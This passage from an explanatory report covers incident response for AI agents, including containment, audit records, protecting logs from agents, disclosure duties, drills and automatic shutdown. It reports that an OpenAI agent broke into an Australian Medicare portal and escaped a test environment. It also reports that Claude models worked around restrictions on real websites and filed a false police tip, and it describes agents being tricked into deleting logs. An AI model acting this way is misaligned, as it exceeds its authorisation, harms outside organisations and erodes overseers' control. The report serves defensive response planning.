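| Text planted in one department's documents | Logs of which agents retrieved the passage | That department's agents, plus any shared agent that read the text |
| Broken gateway or identity service | The registry, since every agent depends on it | All writes, or the whole platform |

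In the delivery-status case, all 40 agents had the updated tool, but only five misread its output. Before responders knew which five, they could have started with the agents that could make payments, send emails or place orders, since those could do the most damage during the search.

Disabling one tenant contains an incident only if the separation between tenants works. In the Dialogflow CX flaw, agents in one project ran code in a shared environment, so shutting down the agent that an attacker had edited could have left others under the attacker's control. An attacker who steals a token from an outside vendor can also keep using it after the organisation switches off its own agent.

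The engineer seldom knows the cause five minutes into an incident. A reasonable first step is to disable all writes through the suspected tool and leave searches running, then narrow or widen the shutdown as evidence comes in. Shutting down the whole platform makes sense if wrong actions continue after the first step, or if responders can no longer trust the gateway, the identity service or the logs. Searches also have to stop if the agents may be leaking data.

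### Records that connect a person to an effect

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an incident in which planning, retrieval and execution agents work together on payments or records and get a wrong result. Each agent makes only part of the decision. Because the logs are scattered and the agents' reasoning is hard to follow, the organisation cannot tell which component or design choice caused the error.

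At the shop, an employee might ask the agents to pay a supplier's $480 invoice. The planning agent creates the task, the retrieval agent finds an old version of the invoice that shows $4,800, and the execution agent pays that amount. Each agent's log looks normal by itself. Investigators can connect the logs only if every component records the same task number.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
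| Person who started the work | An accounts employee, from the verified login |
| Agent and task | Execution agent, task 5521 |
| Release | The fingerprint of the bill of materials |
| Information used | Invoice 77, first version, supplied by the retrieval agent |
| Policy decision and approval | Allowed under policy 22, which requires no approval below $5,000 |
| Action | Pay $4,800 to the supplier |
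| Effect | The bank's payment reference and the amount that left the account |

OpenAI's minimum list covers most of these. OpenAI also recommends recording the result separately from the attempt, so that responders can tell a blocked payment from a completed one. A reference to the ticket can often replace the customer's full message, which keeps personal data out of a log that many people may have to read during an incident.

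Even complete records may not settle who was at fault. The retrieval agent found the wrong invoice, but somebody also built an execution agent that never compared the amount with the one on the supplier's latest invoice. The agencies recommend an accident-investigation method called Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes across the whole system instead of in one broken part. It suits this case because replacing the retrieval agent would not add the missing comparison.

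### Keeping agents away from the logs

If an agent can change the logs, an attacker who tricks it can erase evidence of the attack. In the agencies' firewall scenario, the malicious insider did this by adding log deletion to a routine request for a security update. The six agencies recommend running agents in closed environments with no write access to logs, and requiring a person's approval before any log is deleted.

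Agents' actions still have to be logged. The gateway and the harness can write the entries to an append-only store, using a credential that no agent can access. The agent's explanation of what it did should go in a separate field, since it may be wrong. The agencies also advise using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system logs. For refunds, the best check is the payment system's own list, because no agent writes to it.

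### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

The agent, an internal OpenAI one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had been given the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, on Medicare's statistics site, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the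 agent had seen patients' records or passwords, or deleted anything.

Creating the file was a write, though a trivial one, so the agent completed an unauthorised action even if the reading is not counted. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed several government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws largely on the Guardian's reporting, counts four affected systems.

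| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They start checking the flaw and strengthening the site | 87 |
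| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and inform the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 22 September | They contact OpenAI for details | 95 |

(Some accounts give 18 June for the breach and count 84 days to the email, because it was still the 18th in the United States.)

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It did so because its agent had escaped from a test environment in July and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The search was a good use of the "learn" stage, but OpenAI's monitoring had missed a break-in at a government site when it happened.

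The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse than the 54 days before that record. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short message naming the site and the flaw would have been enough for the agency to start repairs. While the flaw remained, anyone else who found it could have used it too.

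The government lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed a public tips inbox that staff checked once a day, so the email waited almost 36 hours, and then a weekend passed. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures worked for malicious attacks but not for a novel incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how unusual the breach was, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

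OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon said OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

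### The false police tip

Three days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had been taken as real, detectives could have spent those two months following it.

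| | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and the police site |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Up to 54 days, through a review that followed another incident | About two months, including notification |
| Notification | A further 29 days, by email to a public inbox | Part of the same two months |
| Containment | The agency started strengthening its site on day 87, and OpenAI later reported new safeguards | Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations |

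Neither company could contain its incident alone. OpenAI could restrict its own agents, but only Services Australia could repair the Medicare site, and only the police could remove a tip from their files. Late notification therefore delays containment at the affected organisation, even if the company that ran the agent acted quickly on its own systems.

Anthropic's suspension covered all its internal evaluations, although only a limited number of actions prompted it. It caused fairly little disruption because no customers depended on those tests, but tests without the live internet may be less informative about how a model behaves there. The same step would be much more disruptive for a company that runs 40 agents for paying customers.

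OpenAI calls the Medicare breach "a new kind of cyber incident". In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that recent failures in AI companies' tests came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people running them, and that security standards several years old would have prevented them. Thallam is persuasive on prevention, because an agent with no route to the internet can't break into a Medicare site. But once the agent had broken in, the government's procedures did not fit an intruder that had no criminal purpose and whose owner didn't know what it had done. Companies should also include test agents in their registries and response plans, since both incidents came from the companies' own testing or internal use.

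### Which reporting duties apply

No general law requires a company to report every agent incident. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide what to report, when and how. Existing reporting duties depend on what data the incident exposed, how much harm it caused and who made the model.

**Personal data.** Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. An organisation that only suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires organisations to report breaches that put people at risk. These laws are the most likely to matter to the shop because they apply whether an agent, an employee or a thief caused the breach.

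The Australian duty to report a breach falls on whoever held the information. In the Medicare case that was Services Australia, which could not report a breach it did not know about. If OpenAI is right that the agent saw no personal information, the duty did not arise.

A legal duty to report breaches doesn't guarantee speed either. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of Services Australia's record from 2018–19 to 2024–25. Of the 165 breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator, it reported 117 (71%) 50 or more days after learning of them. OpenAI, which had no such duty, took 29 days to tell the agency about the Medicare breach.

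**Advanced AI models.** Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3 limits these to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Many agent incidents are much less serious than this. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discusses a report that the Act may not have required. The shop does not provide such a model, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

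PM&C's review recommends that Australia consider making it mandatory to report, by set deadlines, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty and set no start date. Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027. In the United States, Thallam suggests that Congress could set up a reporting system.

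Unauthorised access can also be a crime. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system enters a computer without a person directing it. Criminal penalties may deter carelessness, but they could make a company slower to admit what its agent did.

The shop can write notification times into its contracts with the courier, the payment company and the platform provider without waiting for a law to require them. For instance, the contracts could require a first notice within 24 hours and details later. The shop should promise these companies the same.

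### Recovery and drills

Recovery means repairing what the agent changed, by restoring data or compensating customers, and then deciding when the agent may resume. The shop should set the conditions for resuming in advance. For the refund agent, these might be that the engineer has found the cause, accounts has checked the refunds from the affected period, and the old queue is empty or sorted. Without such a list, whoever complains most about the delay tends to decide.

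OpenAI recommends two drills before an organisation gives its agents broad autonomy. One simulates a compromised tool, and the other an attempt to send out sensitive data. The shop could run the first by putting a deliberately faulty delivery-status tool in its test system on a Saturday, and measuring:

- How long it takes someone to notice
- How long the engineer takes to stop the agent
- When the last token stops working
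- How long the platform team needs to list the other agents with that tool

A dashboard may show the agent as stopped long before its last access token stops working, so this delay is easy to overlook. The shop should also have an outsider send a warning to its public contact address on a Friday evening, because Services Australia's experience suggests that such a message can wait for days.

Agents can help respond to an incident, for example by reconstructing what happened from thousands of log entries. They should have read-only access to the logs. Where possible, they should also run on a different release from the agents under investigation, so that one fault doesn't affect both.

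### When should software shut agents down?

An automatic shutdown can act within seconds, while an engineer may take half an hour to wake up and log in. But the shutdown will also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to steps that the organisation has approved in advance and whose effects are well understood, and would have people handle serious or ambiguous incidents. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

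The choice depends on what a pause costs and how often the alarm is right. Suppose a rule pauses the refund agent for an hour whenever its refunds look unusual. The pause delays about 17 genuine refunds, at a cost of perhaps $5 each in staff time and lost goodwill, or $85 in total. With the hourly cap of 40 refunds suggested earlier, an unchecked fault could lose up to $2,000 in that hour. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

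85 / 2,000 ≈ 4.3%

Suppose also that a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and that the alarm catches 90% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal hours. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%

Eleven out of twelve pauses would be false alarms, and the rule would still save money.

Stopping the whole platform, by contrast, should wait until an engineer has checked the alarm. Suppose an hour with all 40 agents stopped costs the shop $3,000, and a failed shared control could lose $2,000 per agent, or $80,000, in the same hour. A shutdown then pays if the chance of a real failure exceeds 3,000 / 80,000, or about 3.8%. The shared control in the earlier example had a 0.2% chance of failing in a year. If its alarm catches every failure but also gives one false alarm a year, the chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.2%, far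 too low to justify an automatic shutdown. If the engineer's check takes ten minutes, a real failure could cost about $13,000 in the meantime.

These figures are invented, and a shop with little cash might still prefer false alarms to a small chance of losing $80,000. It could also choose a partial stop, in which the software pauses only payments and deletions across the platform while agents continue to answer questions and prepare refunds for employees to issue. The agencies call this kind of partial operation "graceful degradation".

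Attackers can exploit an automatic shutdown too. If 20 suspicious tickets in an hour are enough to pause refunds, a malicious customer can keep triggering the pause by sending 20 every hour. Pausing only the refunds connected to the suspicious tickets would limit the disruption, if the alarm can identify them.

In some services, shutting down a faulty agent can do more harm than the fault itself. If a hospital's agent orders slightly too much medicine, for example, an automatic shutdown could leave a ward without supplies. Organisations that run such services need staff who can take over the work by hand before they let software switch the agent off, and their drills should test that handover as well as the shutdown.
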